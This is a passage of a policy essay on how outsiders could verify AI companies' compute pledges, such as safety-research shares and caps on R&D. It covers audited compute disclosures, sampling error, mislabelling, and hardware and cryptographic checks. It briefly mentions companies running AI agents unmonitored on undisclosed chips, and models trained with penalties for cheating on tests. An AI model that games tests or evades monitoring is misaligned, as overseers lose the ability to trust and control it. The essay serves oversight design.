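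She also argues that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. In a compute audit, an accountant would know how to reconcile job records with cloud bills, but might not be able to tell whether a reinforcement learning experiment was safety research. A machine learning researcher could probably judge the experiment but might not notice that a bill was missing. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing organisations could form consortia or use subcontractors to cover such gaps.

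The companies could still use the accord to check compute promises without a new law. If a company included a minimum share of compute for safety in its internal controls, the outside auditor would have a reason to test it, and the board committee would hear if the company missed it. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and they could use those meetings to define safety compute. Even a modest agreement, such as one on whether to include misuse classifiers, would make the companies' figures easier to compare.

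### Secrecy and security

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit what auditors see and publish. Anthropic's policy lists four reasons for redacting a Risk Report: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The first two matter most for compute. Cloud providers may forbid a company from revealing the contract terms. If competitors learned that a developer had moved a third of its research compute to one method, they could reasonably guess that the method was working.

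Each outsider given access is also another person a spy could target. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarise or analyse material too secret to share directly. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms.

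Compute audits should be less of a security problem than audits of the models themselves. To measure the share of compute spent on safety, an auditor needs records of chips, jobs and projects, but not a copy of the model or instructions for getting around its safeguards. Classifying the projects is the difficult part, because the auditor has to learn what the company's researchers are trying to do. The company could keep that work on its premises and let the auditor take away only the totals.

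The public could then get a useful answer without the details. For example, an auditor might report that safety research received between 5% and 7% of R&D compute in a quarter, under a published definition, and that the company supplied every record the auditor requested. Competitors would learn neither the size of the company's fleet nor what its researchers were working on. A percentage would not be enough to verify a promise like OpenAI's, which referred to a fixed amount of compute in a growing fleet. The auditor would need to know that amount in GPU-hours, but could publish only whether the company had delivered it.

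## Audited reports of how compute is used

To confirm even a rough safety share, an auditor needs records of what the company's chips were doing. The AI Futures Project published a design for such records in November 2026. It calls the resulting reports verified compute allocation disclosures. They regularly describe how a company uses its compute, and an outside auditor checks them. Lifland argued for these disclosures on 10 November, and Dean and Larsen set out a procedure a week later.

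### From job logs to a published report

The company first logs every workload (any job that runs on its chips) in a single database. Each entry records the job's GPU-hours, chip type and time window, the person or account responsible, and other details that depend on the kind of work.

| Workload | Further details in the log |
|---|---|
| R&D | Code and datasets; links to the jobs and AI agents it started, and to any agent that started it |
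| Serving customers | Model, number of tokens, transcript, whether the exchange feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | The same, with links to any R&D jobs the model launched |
| Monitoring | Model, number of tokens, transcript, link to the work it monitors |

Some customers have agreements that bar the company from keeping their data, so the log has no transcripts for them. The links between jobs matter because AI agents can launch work themselves. If an agent starts fifty experiments overnight, the links let an auditor trace them to the researcher who gave the agent its task.

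One entry in Dean and Larsen's mock log records a training script that used 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. The company converts such figures to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and the conversion rate can change the result a good deal. Suppose a company does its capabilities R&D on 60,000 new chips and everything else on 60,000 H100s. If it counts each new chip as two H100s, capabilities R&D accounts for 67% of its compute. If it counts each as three, the share is 75%. Both rates could be defensible, because a new chip speeds up some jobs more than others. Dean and Larsen propose that the company publish its rates, but a reader would also need the number of chips of each type to recalculate the shares.

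SB 27, a California bill introduced on 8 December 2026, would cap the share of compute that the largest developers use for frontier R&D. It measures compute in operations and lets each developer choose how to count them. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) warn that a developer could pick whichever counting method and assignment of chips to jobs gives the lowest R&D share. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

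The company then sorts the jobs into capabilities work and other work, partly with AI and partly by hand. It also estimates idle compute: machines kept spare in case others fail, downtime, and new racks not yet in use. Idle chips don't appear in a log of jobs, so the natural way to estimate their share is to subtract the logged GPU-hours from the total available. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s has 33.6 million GPU-hours available in two weeks. If its log accounts for 31.2 million, the other 2.4 million, or 7%, should be idle time. But an unlogged job would leave the same gap, so the auditor needs separate evidence that those chips were idle, perhaps from checks on the chips themselves.

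Finally, the company publishes the result, for example every two weeks, and an auditor verifies it. Besides the shares and conversion rates, the report would include the method, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, an estimated error rate and a description of a random sample of projects. Frequent reports make sense when a company can move chips between uses quickly. According to Anthropic's stock-market filing, which Gan cites, all of Anthropic's compute is one interchangeable pool that the company can use for customers, research or its own needs. Dean and Larsen would start by putting the report in the company's SB 53 framework.

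### Reading the example disclosure

In full, the report from Dean and Larsen's invented company would look like this:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Customer use fed back into training | 2% |

They describe the last line as part of customer use, but the shares add up to 100% only if its 2% is added to the 19%, which brings customer use to 21%. The 2% also helps to build later models, so capabilities work benefits from 66% of the company's compute. The last line may need correcting after publication, because a company could train in June on conversations that its March report counted as ordinary customer service.

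The closest thing to a safety share is non-capabilities R&D as a fraction of all R&D:

4 ÷ (64 + 4) = 5.9%

This happens to be almost the same as Anthropic's own 6% for a week in July. It also depends heavily on how the company labels its projects.

| Change to the example | Calculation | Safety share of R&D |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 ÷ 68 | 5.9% |
| Move 1 point from capabilities to non-capabilities | 5 ÷ 68 | 7.4% |
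| Move 2 points | 6 ÷ 68 | 8.8% |
| Move 4 points | 8 ÷ 68 | 11.8% |
| Move 2 points the other way | 2 ÷ 68 | 2.9% |
| Count safeguard classifiers as safety R&D | 8 ÷ 72 | 11.1% |
| Add customer use fed back into training to capabilities | 4 ÷ 70 | 5.7% |

Relabelling two percentage points of compute from capabilities to safety lowers the capabilities share from 64% to 62%, which few readers would notice, but raises the safety share by half, from 4% to 6%. A company that had promised safety 10% of its combined capabilities and safety compute could reach that figure by relabelling 2.8 points, less than a twentieth of its capabilities work.

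Honest mistakes would also tend to inflate the safety share. If the AI system that sorts the jobs mislabeled 2% of the compute in each R&D category, it would count 1.28 points of capabilities work as safety and only 0.08 points of safety work as capabilities. The company would then report a safety share of 7.6% instead of 5.9%, and about a quarter of the compute it reported as safety research would be capabilities work.

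### Checking the records and finding what is missing

Lifland's two checks, on the compute the auditor can see and on whether any is missing, require different kinds of work.

To check the visible compute, the auditor can start by picking entries from the log, then read the code, ask the researchers what each job was for and decide whether its label is right. The auditor can also add up the GPU-hours itself and follow the links from an AI agent to the experiments that agent launched.

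Checking the log's entries will not reveal a cluster that was never recorded there. To find one, the auditor has to start from outside evidence, such as chip purchases, leases, cloud bills and electricity use, and check whether the log accounts for all of it. Financial auditors do the same to find unpaid bills that a company has left out of its books, using sources such as later bank payments and suppliers' statements.

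How much unreported compute matters depends on the commitment. Suppose the company in the example has another 10,000 H100-equivalents that it did not report, all used for capabilities R&D. Its safety share of R&D would be 5.1% (4 ÷ 78) instead of 5.9%, which is a small error. Now suppose the company has the same unreported chips but is subject to a 15% cap on capabilities R&D and reports exactly 15%. Its true share would be 23% (25 ÷ 110), about one and a half times the cap. The unreported chips alone could also train the hypothetical model from the first section in under six months, so they could be enough to break a limit on large training runs.

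Compute outside the company also matters, because a developer could benefit from research that runs on someone else's chips. Dean and Larsen are particularly worried about outside compute and misclassified projects, since both can distort a report without anyone deliberately lying. They recommend that each report state that the company is not using outside compute or misclassifying projects. A specific denial would be easier to prove false than a general assurance that the figures are fair.

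They also acknowledge that executives might lie and that employees might conspire without their leaders' knowledge. Still, they expect a reporting requirement to prompt a lot of checking inside the company, because the chief executive and the board would want to be sure they were not signing something false. This is plausible. Since 2002, US chief executives have had to personally certify their companies' financial reports, which gives them a similar reason to ask questions before signing.

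### What a clean sample proves

The published report would describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn at random with probability proportional to the compute they used. A project that used a tenth of the category's compute would have a one in ten chance of selection at each draw. The sample therefore estimates the share of compute that is mislabelled, so one huge mislabelled project counts for more than a dozen tiny ones.

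If an auditor draws n projects and finds every label correct, the highest error rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 draws the limit is 9.5%, meaning that if 9.5% of the compute had the wrong label, the sample would include none of it one time in twenty. The last column of the table applies the limit to the 4% of compute that goes to non-capabilities R&D in the example.

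| Draws without an error | Highest plausible error rate | Share of the company's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 1.0 points |
| 30 | 9.5% | 0.4 points |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.1 points |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.04 points |

An error rate of up to 9.5% is quite a good result here, because at worst 0.4 of the 4 points would be capabilities work, and the true safety share of R&D would be 5.3% instead of 5.9%. The category's small size makes the share sensitive to labels, but it also helps the auditor, because any capabilities work that inflates the safety figure has to be in that category. The audit would almost certainly catch the sorting system with a 2% error rate too. With a quarter of the category mislabelled, all 30 draws would be correctly labelled only about once in 5,000 tries.

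A cap on capabilities R&D is harder to check by sampling. Capabilities work could be recorded under any other label, including customers, classifiers and idle chips, which account for 32% of compute in the example. An auditor who drew 30 jobs from the whole company and found no errors could rule out only errors above 9.5% of all its compute, more than twice the size of the safety category. To lower that limit to 0.4 points, the auditor would need nearly 800 draws with no errors.

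Regular reports would add to the evidence. Thirty draws every two weeks make 780 a year, and if none revealed an error, the average error rate over the year would probably be below 0.4%. But the year could still include a two-week period with a much higher rate. If a company mislabelled 5% of the category in one such period, a sample of 30 would miss it about a fifth of the time.

The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise a wrong label. If they spot only half of the mislabelled projects they examine, finding no errors in a sample of 30 is consistent with an error rate of 19%. Finding a single error among the 30 raises the limit to about 15%, even if reviewers catch every wrong label. The auditor also has to draw the sample after the company has finalised its labels, or the company could correct the labels of the selected projects before the review.

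### Research that serves both purposes

Reviewers will find many projects hard to label as safety or capabilities research. The AI Futures Project wrote in August that most research would probably mix the two, and that a regulator would find them very difficult to separate because the company knows far more about each project and the line is unclear anyway.

Dean and Larsen count mixed work as capabilities work, which includes experiments to improve algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training more capable models, and the company's own use of AI for any of these. They admit they cannot define the boundary precisely. Their main definition excludes work with any positive effect on capabilities, but their other definitions are looser and allow non-capabilities R&D to have "minimal" effects. Read strictly, the main definition might leave almost no safety research to report,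 since even a study of why a model lies could suggest how to make it more useful.

They argue that the exact definition matters little, provided that a company can't use its non-capabilities compute to make large gains in capability. This is reasonable for a cap, which is meant to slow those gains, but not for a promise to fund safety research, because the definition can determine whether the company has kept its promise. Suppose that 10 of the 64 points of capabilities R&D in the example are mixed projects, such as training a model to follow instructions more faithfully. The safety share of R&D is 5.9% if they all count as capabilities, 13.2% if the company splits them evenly between the two, and 20.6% if they all count as safety. A company that pledged 10% would break its pledge under the first rule and keep it under the other two.

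The strict rule leaves less room for relabelling, but it could do harm under a tight cap. Mixed safety work would compete with pure capabilities research for the same limited compute, and a company short of chips might well cut the mixed work first. The design does allow a company to report mixed work on a separate line, which would at least let readers apply whichever rule they prefer.

The AI Futures Project's August plan would avoid the classification problem for a safety minimum by making companies publish the research. It also describes a competing approach, in which auditors confirm that the compute went to safety research and then estimate how much the company would gain by using the findings to make its models more capable. Regulators would adjust the minimum to allow for that gain. An estimate suits mixed projects better than a yes-or-no label, but it is much harder for the auditor,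 who would have to predict the value of an idea before anyone had used it.

### The 6% error estimate

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, since a company under a cap would have strong reasons to cheat. They describe several weak points in the logging, the classification and the account of the company's chips. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to cheat.

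The 6% figure comes from Dean and Larsen's own analysis of how a company might evade an audit and how well extra safeguards would work. Nobody has measured it on a real company's records. Dean and Larsen say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal, so the 6% deserves at least as much doubt.

Even so, an error of about 6% would be good enough for their purpose. If this means six percentage points of all compute, a company reporting 15% for capabilities R&D might really be using 21%. That would exceed the cap but still be about a third of the 64% in the example, so most of the intended slowdown would remain.

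A 6% error would be far too large for measuring a safety share. Six percentage points is more than the 4% of compute that goes to all non-capabilities R&D. Even if the error applied only to the capabilities figure, it would be almost 4 points (6% of 64). A company that made a safety pledge would therefore need a separate error estimate for its safety share, and a random sample of its projects is the obvious way to get one.

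### Which limits depend on these reports

Lifland argues that nearly every limit on AI development short of switching off the chips depends on reports like these, including limits that never mention compute. For example, to verify a waiting period before a company can use a new model for its own research, an auditor has to know that no internal job is running the model and that the company isn't using an outside customer's account to do the research and bring back the results. A rule that requires monitoring of AI agents is no use if the company runs some agents unmonitored on chips nobody knows about. Even a requirement for safeguards usually implies a limit, because the company has to stop doing something until the safeguards are in place.

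He also argues that watching large training runs is not enough. If a company delays a run but continues its research, better methods accumulate and the next run can produce a sudden jump in capability. In the meantime, a competitor or a foreign government could steal the unused methods. To slow this research, someone has to track many smaller experiments, which a system built to detect enormous training runs would miss.

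His argument is strongest on missing compute. Almost any rule requires a full inventory of chips, because a company could evade it with a secret cluster. His case for classifying every job applies to fewer rules. For example, an auditor could check a ban on training runs above a certain size with an inventory and a record of the largest jobs, without deciding which smaller jobs count as safety research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on total R&D compute, which would also avoid the need to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. But the cap would restrict safety research along with everything else.

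Experts who disagree about limits might still want the same records. The researcher Evan Hubinger would rather block the internal use of new models than move compute away from capabilities R&D. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider compute caps about as good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. Amodei prefers to block models that reach dangerous capabilities without matching improvements in safety, but Lifland disagrees with him on this. All three approaches would need a way to find out what a company was running on its chips.

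There may be a cheaper way to get much of the benefit. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested that whistleblower protections and employee interviews might be enough to verify a minimum share of compute for customers, if the government were willing to punish violations harshly. People would have to build, power and run a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips, and any of them could report it. Employees would be less useful for checking a disputed label, because colleagues may honestly disagree about what a project is for.

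### Cost, secrecy and the lack of a full trial

Reviewing projects should cost little compared with the compute itself. If each review takes two hours, a sample of 300 every two weeks would need 600 hours, or seven to eight full-time reviewers. At $200 an hour, that is $120,000, while 100,000 H100-equivalents at $2 an hour each cost $67 million over the same two weeks. The larger cost is probably the logging, particularly for a company that uses several kinds of chip from several cloud providers, and the time its researchers spend explaining their work.

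Secrecy is a more serious objection. A fortnightly report could show competitors when a company had started a large training run, because the share of its compute used for capabilities would jump. Publishing a few months late would reduce this problem but make the report less useful during rapid change. Dean and Larsen's choice of sample helps, since the company would publish descriptions only of non-capabilities projects and could keep its most valuable research secret. Lifland considers publication desirable but less necessary than the audit. A private report would be enough for a regulator enforcing a cap, but it would give the public little reason to believe a company's claim to be keeping a voluntary promise.

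Auditors would also see customers' conversations in some of the logs. The AI Futures Project points out that an AI system could review these conversations and then have its memory wiped, which is not possible with a human auditor. The system's conclusions would still need checking, especially if the audited company had built it.

The United Nations study lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that outsiders could verify already or in the near future. No developer has yet demonstrated this in a full trial, from logs to an independently audited public report. Anthropic has come closest with its September figures, but they covered only one week, and nobody outside the company had checked them when they were published. A proper trial would run for several reporting periods so that auditors could see whether the labels stayed consistent as projects changed. It would also include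 errors planted in the records to test whether the auditors found them.

Companies could run that trial before anyone agreed on a limit. The AI Futures Project recommended in August that government and companies at least pilot the verification, even if they weren't yet enforcing anything. Dean and Larsen add that regulators could write a workable rule faster if companies had already built and tested the system, and that competitors could then trust a company that said it was slowing down. Leicht, who thinks many proposed ways to slow AI are flawed, also wants people to develop enforcement methods now, because he expects policymakers to adopt bad ones later if nothing better is ready.

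California's SB 27 would require the largest developers to report how they allocate their compute. The bill's cap on R&D would take effect on 1 April 2027, but independent verification of the reports would not start until 1 October 2028. Lifland and colleagues point out that the regulator would have no auditing power in the meantime, so for 18 months the state would have to rely on the companies' own figures to enforce the cap.

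## Checks built on hardware, training records and cryptography

Researchers are developing checks that rely less on a company's own figures, using chips, power meters, saved training data and mathematical proofs. Each check helps answer one or two of four questions: how much compute a company has, how much a particular job used, what the job did, and what it was for. A promise to run tests after a fourfold increase in compute depends mainly on the second question, while a limit on large training runs depends mainly on the first two. A commitment to reserve a share of compute for safety work depends on all four.

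### Counting chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a directory that tracks every AI chip from the factory to its owner. This looked feasible because fewer than two dozen factories at the time could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Inspectors would check a random sample of the listed chips to confirm that their owners still had them.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates such a registry as near-term, meaning it needs engineering work but no new basic research. Cloud providers' billing records are already available and show which types of chips a customer rented and for how long. But each provider has records only of its own customers, and none of these records cover chips that a developer owns and runs itself.

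*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using data centre suppliers' records, satellite and infrared images, and inspections to find sites missing from an inventory. A company could make this easier by publishing the location, ownership and energy source of its large clusters. Belfield argues that publishing these details would reveal less than it seems to, because a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for training frontier models and its power supply is often visible from above.

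### From a power reading to GPU-hours

An outsider can also estimate a site's compute from its electricity use. As an invented but plausible example, suppose a data centre contains only H100 chips and draws an average of 140 megawatts over a year. Suppose each chip, with its share of the servers, networking and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts on average and is in use 90% of the time.

chips = 140,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW = 100,000

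GPU-hours in a year = 100,000 × 8,760 × 0.9 = 788 million

Utilisation here means the fraction of hours the GPUs are in use, not the fraction of their top speed they reach, which is used to convert GPU-hours to FLOP. The table shows how modest changes to the two assumptions affect the result.

| | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per chip | 1.6 kW | 1.4 kW | 1.2 kW |
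| Number of chips | 87,500 | 100,000 | 117,000 |
| Hours in use | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| GPU-hours in a year | 613 million | 788 million | 971 million |
| 5% safety share | 31 million | 39 million | 49 million |

The low and high estimates differ by 358 million GPU-hours, about nine times the 39 million that a 5% safety share would require. The true range is probably somewhat narrower, because busy chips draw more power and the extreme assumptions don't fit together well. Even so, the company's logs could omit as much compute as the whole pledge without making the power reading look wrong.

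The estimate is more useful if other evidence confirms that safety research used 39 million GPU-hours, because the safety share would then be between 4.1% and 6.4% of the total. A chip count would help more. If an auditor knew that the site had exactly 100,000 chips and knew the share of hours they were in use to within two percentage points, the total would be accurate to within 18 million GPU-hours, less than half the pledge.

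*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that power readings for a whole data centre would be ineffective as a check if the site also ran other power-hungry work.

### What finer measurements add

Measuring each chip's power does not remove the uncertainty. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates the maximum undeclared computation on an Nvidia A100 that could be consistent with a power reading. The result is a fraction of what the chip could do in the same period at top speed, using the number format the operator declared. The fraction can exceed 1 because chips run some formats faster than others. Each row of the table also applies the conditions in the rows above it.

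| What the verifier knows or assumes | Computation the reading cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| Total power, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again on the verifier's own chips | 0.34 |
| Any undeclared work uses at least as much energy per operation as the two model components tested | 0.071 |
| The chip's background power is that of a chip already in use | 0.059 |

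These are upper limits, and the first is probably too pessimistic, although Kimpson and colleagues confirmed in an experiment that the true value in that case is at least 0.41. The second and later rows require a trusted way to observe the chip's clock speed, which no verifier yet has. Even the lowest value is slightly more than 5% of the chip's capacity. The researchers calculate that it would fall to 0.03 if a trusted sensor also reported the background power. They did not extend the limits to a whole data centre.

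The pattern of the current reveals more about what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested this on a single Nvidia H200 with a current probe on its supply cable. Kimpson recorded the chip while it was idle or serving a model, then fitted a detector that flagged anything different. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. When it ran continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of undeclared training, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

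This could help auditors confirm that supposedly idle chips were idle. But the experiment used a very small model, with 168 million parameters. If the false alarm rate stayed the same, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a large site would need a much lower rate or a way to combine the signals. The detector also depends on a complete and honest recording of the permitted work. It can distinguish training a model from serving one, but does not show whether the model is serving customers or the company's own researchers.

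### Replaying parts of a training run

Training records can show how much compute a job used and what it did. Shavit's scheme works in four steps:

1. At random times, software built into each chip saves a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The fingerprint is a short code, called a hash, that would change if the weights did.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, with its data, settings and regular copies of the whole model, called checkpoints.
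3. Inspectors collect the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the developer has to produce a transcript that accounts for each one.
4. The inspectors choose some segments of the transcript, train again from one checkpoint to the next, and compare the result with the developer's.

The last step would use a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer could load its data there without showing it to the inspectors, who would learn only whether the run matched the transcript and followed the rules.

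Inspectors can catch large training runs by examining relatively few chips, because these runs leave fingerprints on many of them. In Shavit's calculations for a company with 100,000 H100s, each chip saves a fingerprint about every ten days. Inspectors would need to examine about 60 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run of 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP or more within a month of its end. They would need to examine about 770 a year for runs of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and more than 24,000 for runs the size of two GPT-3s. The scheme is therefore much better for verifying limits on frontier training than for verifying a safety share, which can consist of thousands of small experiments.

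Replay also faced a technical obstacle in 2023, because inspectors could expect only an approximate match. Computers round numbers as they add them, so two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results, and the differences grow during training.

Researchers have since made exact replay work on smaller models. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of every calculation while training a model with 1.6 billion parameters. Anyone can start from checkpoints saved every 100 steps, repeat any step on an ordinary computer, and get exactly the published result. The method gives up some speed and depends on publishing the data and the model. A frontier developer would not publish these, so a frontier version would still need something like Shavit's trusted cluster.

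In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) describe another system, for checking a company that trains a model on a customer's behalf. The company seals its records before the auditor chooses which training steps to repeat. The researchers reproduced 2,100 steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. If an auditor draws 10 steps at random from a run of 200, the chance of finding at least one false step is 5% if the run contains one and 41% if it contains ten. That would be poor protection against a small change to the data, but a compute figure that is wrong enough to matter will usually involve many false steps. If a fifth of the 200 were false, ten draws would include at least one about 90% of the time.

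Replay is well suited to checking a promise to test after a fourfold increase in raw compute, because an auditor could use it to confirm the size of both training runs. Nobody has publicly demonstrated it on a frontier model, and the overhead at that scale is unknown. Shavit expects the overhead to grow in proportion to the developer's compute and thinks companies would accept 1% far more readily than 20%. Each checkpoint of a frontier model could also take terabytes of storage.

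### Signed reports from secure chips

Some chips can provide evidence of what they are running, a process engineers call attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software carries the manufacturer's signature, then uses its own key to sign a report of that software and its settings. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the report came from a genuine chip.

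Ansari explains that the H100 already has these features, which cloud companies use to protect customers' data. In principle, a developer could use them to prove that it kept a training run below a compute threshold, or that it ran a particular safety test and got a particular result. Proof of the test would help verify trigger commitments, because compute figures don't show whether a developer ran the test.

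The main limitation is scale. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that these protections did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, whereas a frontier training run uses thousands. Chips also count their own operations, but manufacturers designed the counters to find faults, not to provide proof to regulators. By one estimate that Ansari cites, a trustworthy meter built into the chip would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to come into wide use. Ansari thinks the meter need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering would leave traces that inspectors could find.

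A signed reply can also help locate a chip. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times its answer. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that running several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. These location checks would help keep an inventory of chips up to date, although they do not show what the chips are doing.

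### Recording network traffic

A verifier could also record what data enters and leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device on every link to the outside world that stores only hashes of the traffic. If the developer later changed its account of a customer's request or the model's answer, that account would not match the stored hashes.

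The device only collects evidence. A separate cluster would later rerun the model on the recorded requests and check whether it gives the recorded answers, and someone would then judge whether the work complied with the rules. The paper focuses on models serving outside customers, so the method could support the figure for customer use in a compute report. Research jobs that run entirely inside the data centre send little data across its outside links, so recording them would require more devices on the internal network, where the chips exchange intermediate results.

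### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing anything else about the data or the model. The developer first publishes a short fingerprint that commits it to particular weights and data. It then writes the computation as a huge set of equations and answers random challenges about them. If it didn't know numbers that satisfied all the equations, it would have only a negligible chance of passing.

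Proofs are quick to check but take a great deal of compute to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of light fine-tuning on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If that ratio held for full training, proving the 42-million-GPU-hour training run of the invented model in the first section would take 42 billion GPU-hours, or 48 years on 100,000 chips.

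Proving small jobs is closer to being practical. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proving times of about 17 to 31 seconds per step. At the faster rate, a developer could prove 10,000 steps in about two days, and a laptop could check the final proof in a fifth of a second.

Proving something about the finished model takes less work. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, then proves the model's score. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof could confirm a safety test result without giving the auditor the model, but it doesn't show how much compute the developer used in training.

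### What a company can do alone

A company can arrange several of these checks without a new law, and the table notes how far each had developed by late 2026.

| Check | What it can establish | Stage | Who can arrange it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Compute a company rented | In use for billing | The company and its suppliers |
| Chip directory with inspections | Whether chips are missing | Inspections feasible, directory needs engineering | States |
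| Site power | A rough total | Meters in use | The company or a state |
| Current probe | Whether a chip is training | Laboratory test on one chip | The company |
| Replay | Size and content of a run | Works on small models | The company, with a trusted cluster |
| Signed chip reports | Software a chip ran | In use for cloud security | The company, but new meters need chip makers |
| Network recording | Traffic in and out | Research | The company |
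| Zero-knowledge proof | That a defined computation took place | Prototypes | The company |

Ansari lists cloud records and attestation among the few methods that suit self-regulation, because companies can adopt them without new hardware or agreement from competitors. Shavit says a responsible company could also publish hashes of its training transcripts and let outsiders practise inspecting its chips. But he says the hashes would not prove that the company had trained no other models.

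A fixed number of GPU-hours is therefore the commitment a company can best prove on its own, because it only needs to show that it used them. To prove a percentage or a cap, the company also needs a complete inventory of its compute. It can support a claim of completeness by opening its records, but it cannot guarantee completeness by itself.

States can compel chip makers and data centres to report, can inspect sites without an invitation, and can use intelligence agencies to look for undeclared chips. The strongest proposal relies on all of these powers. It comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence until it can be made safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a coalition led by the United States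 and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

The agreement described by Scher and colleagues would require any group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. At 40% of top speed, 16 H100s would take five years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, so a group small enough to escape monitoring could not quickly complete a banned run. The invented model would exceed that threshold sixtyfold. The agreement would give verifiers a far better chip inventory than any company could offer, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

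### Why a job was run

Even MIRI's plan uses legal prohibitions and several kinds of verification, as well as controls on chips, to stop research that leads towards superintelligence. Verifying a safety share requires a finer distinction, between safety and capability research, which Gan notes is harder than telling training from serving a model.

Suppose a replay confirms that a job used 200,000 GPU-hours to train a model on programming tasks, with a penalty whenever it cheated on a test. The company could call this safety research, because it makes the model less deceptive, or capability research, because customers will pay more for code that works. The training data, the settings and the finished model would be the same in both cases.

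Cryptography could help an auditor a little with classifying the job. If the company published a hash of the researchers' proposal before the job began, the auditor could confirm that nobody had rewritten the proposal afterwards. The auditor would still have to judge whether the proposed work was safety research.

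## What a second version of these commitments needs

Hardware and cryptography cannot determine what counts as safety research, so a commitment has to define it as fully as possible in advance. The promises AI developers have made since 2023 left most of that definition unspecified. The table compares these promises and includes the Californian and European laws for contrast.

| Commitment | Promise or duty | Measured against | Period | Who checks | After a breach | Changing the terms |
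|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge | 20% of compute for aligning superintelligence | Compute secured by 5 July 2023 | Four years, no schedule | No outside checker named | Nothing stated | No procedure stated |
| Test triggers, from 2023 | Tests at every 2x (OpenAI), 4x (Anthropic) or 6x (Google DeepMind, as an aim) | Effective compute at an earlier point | Ongoing | The companies | No penalty stated | The company revises its framework |
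| Anthropic's interpretability goal | Assessments that use interpretability to learn something new | No amount | By 1 October 2026 | Anthropic | A public grade | At any time, with the old wording archived |
| Anthropic's competitor-contingent commitments | Delay or stronger safeguards in set scenarios | Competitors' models and safeguards | While a scenario lasts | Anthropic | Internal investigation, updates to the board | Board approval, new text public by the day it takes effect |
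| SB 53 | Whatever a large developer puts in its framework | Set by the framework | Set by the framework | California's Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation | New text and reasons within 30 days |
| EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute | Ongoing | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Not in the company's hands |

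In the four voluntary cases, the company interprets its own terms, and outsiders usually learn of a failure only if the company reports it or an insider reveals it. The cases differ most in how specific their terms are, from the three-month testing deadline in Anthropic's first policy to OpenAI's 20% compute pledge, which had no schedule.

The two laws have penalties and an outside enforcer, but neither sets a safety share. A company could make its own safety share enforceable by promising a precise figure in a document that the law enforces. A share that Anthropic promised only in its Responsible Scaling Policy might fall outside SB 53's duty to comply, because Anthropic calls that policy voluntary and, as Williams and Freund note, has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations.

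### Fixing how much the company owes

OpenAI measured its 20% against a fixed total, so safety research's share of the company's compute could shrink as the company bought more chips. A better commitment would promise a share of the compute the company uses in each reporting period. R&D compute is a better base for that share than total compute, because safety research has to keep up with the company's other research, not with its number of customers.

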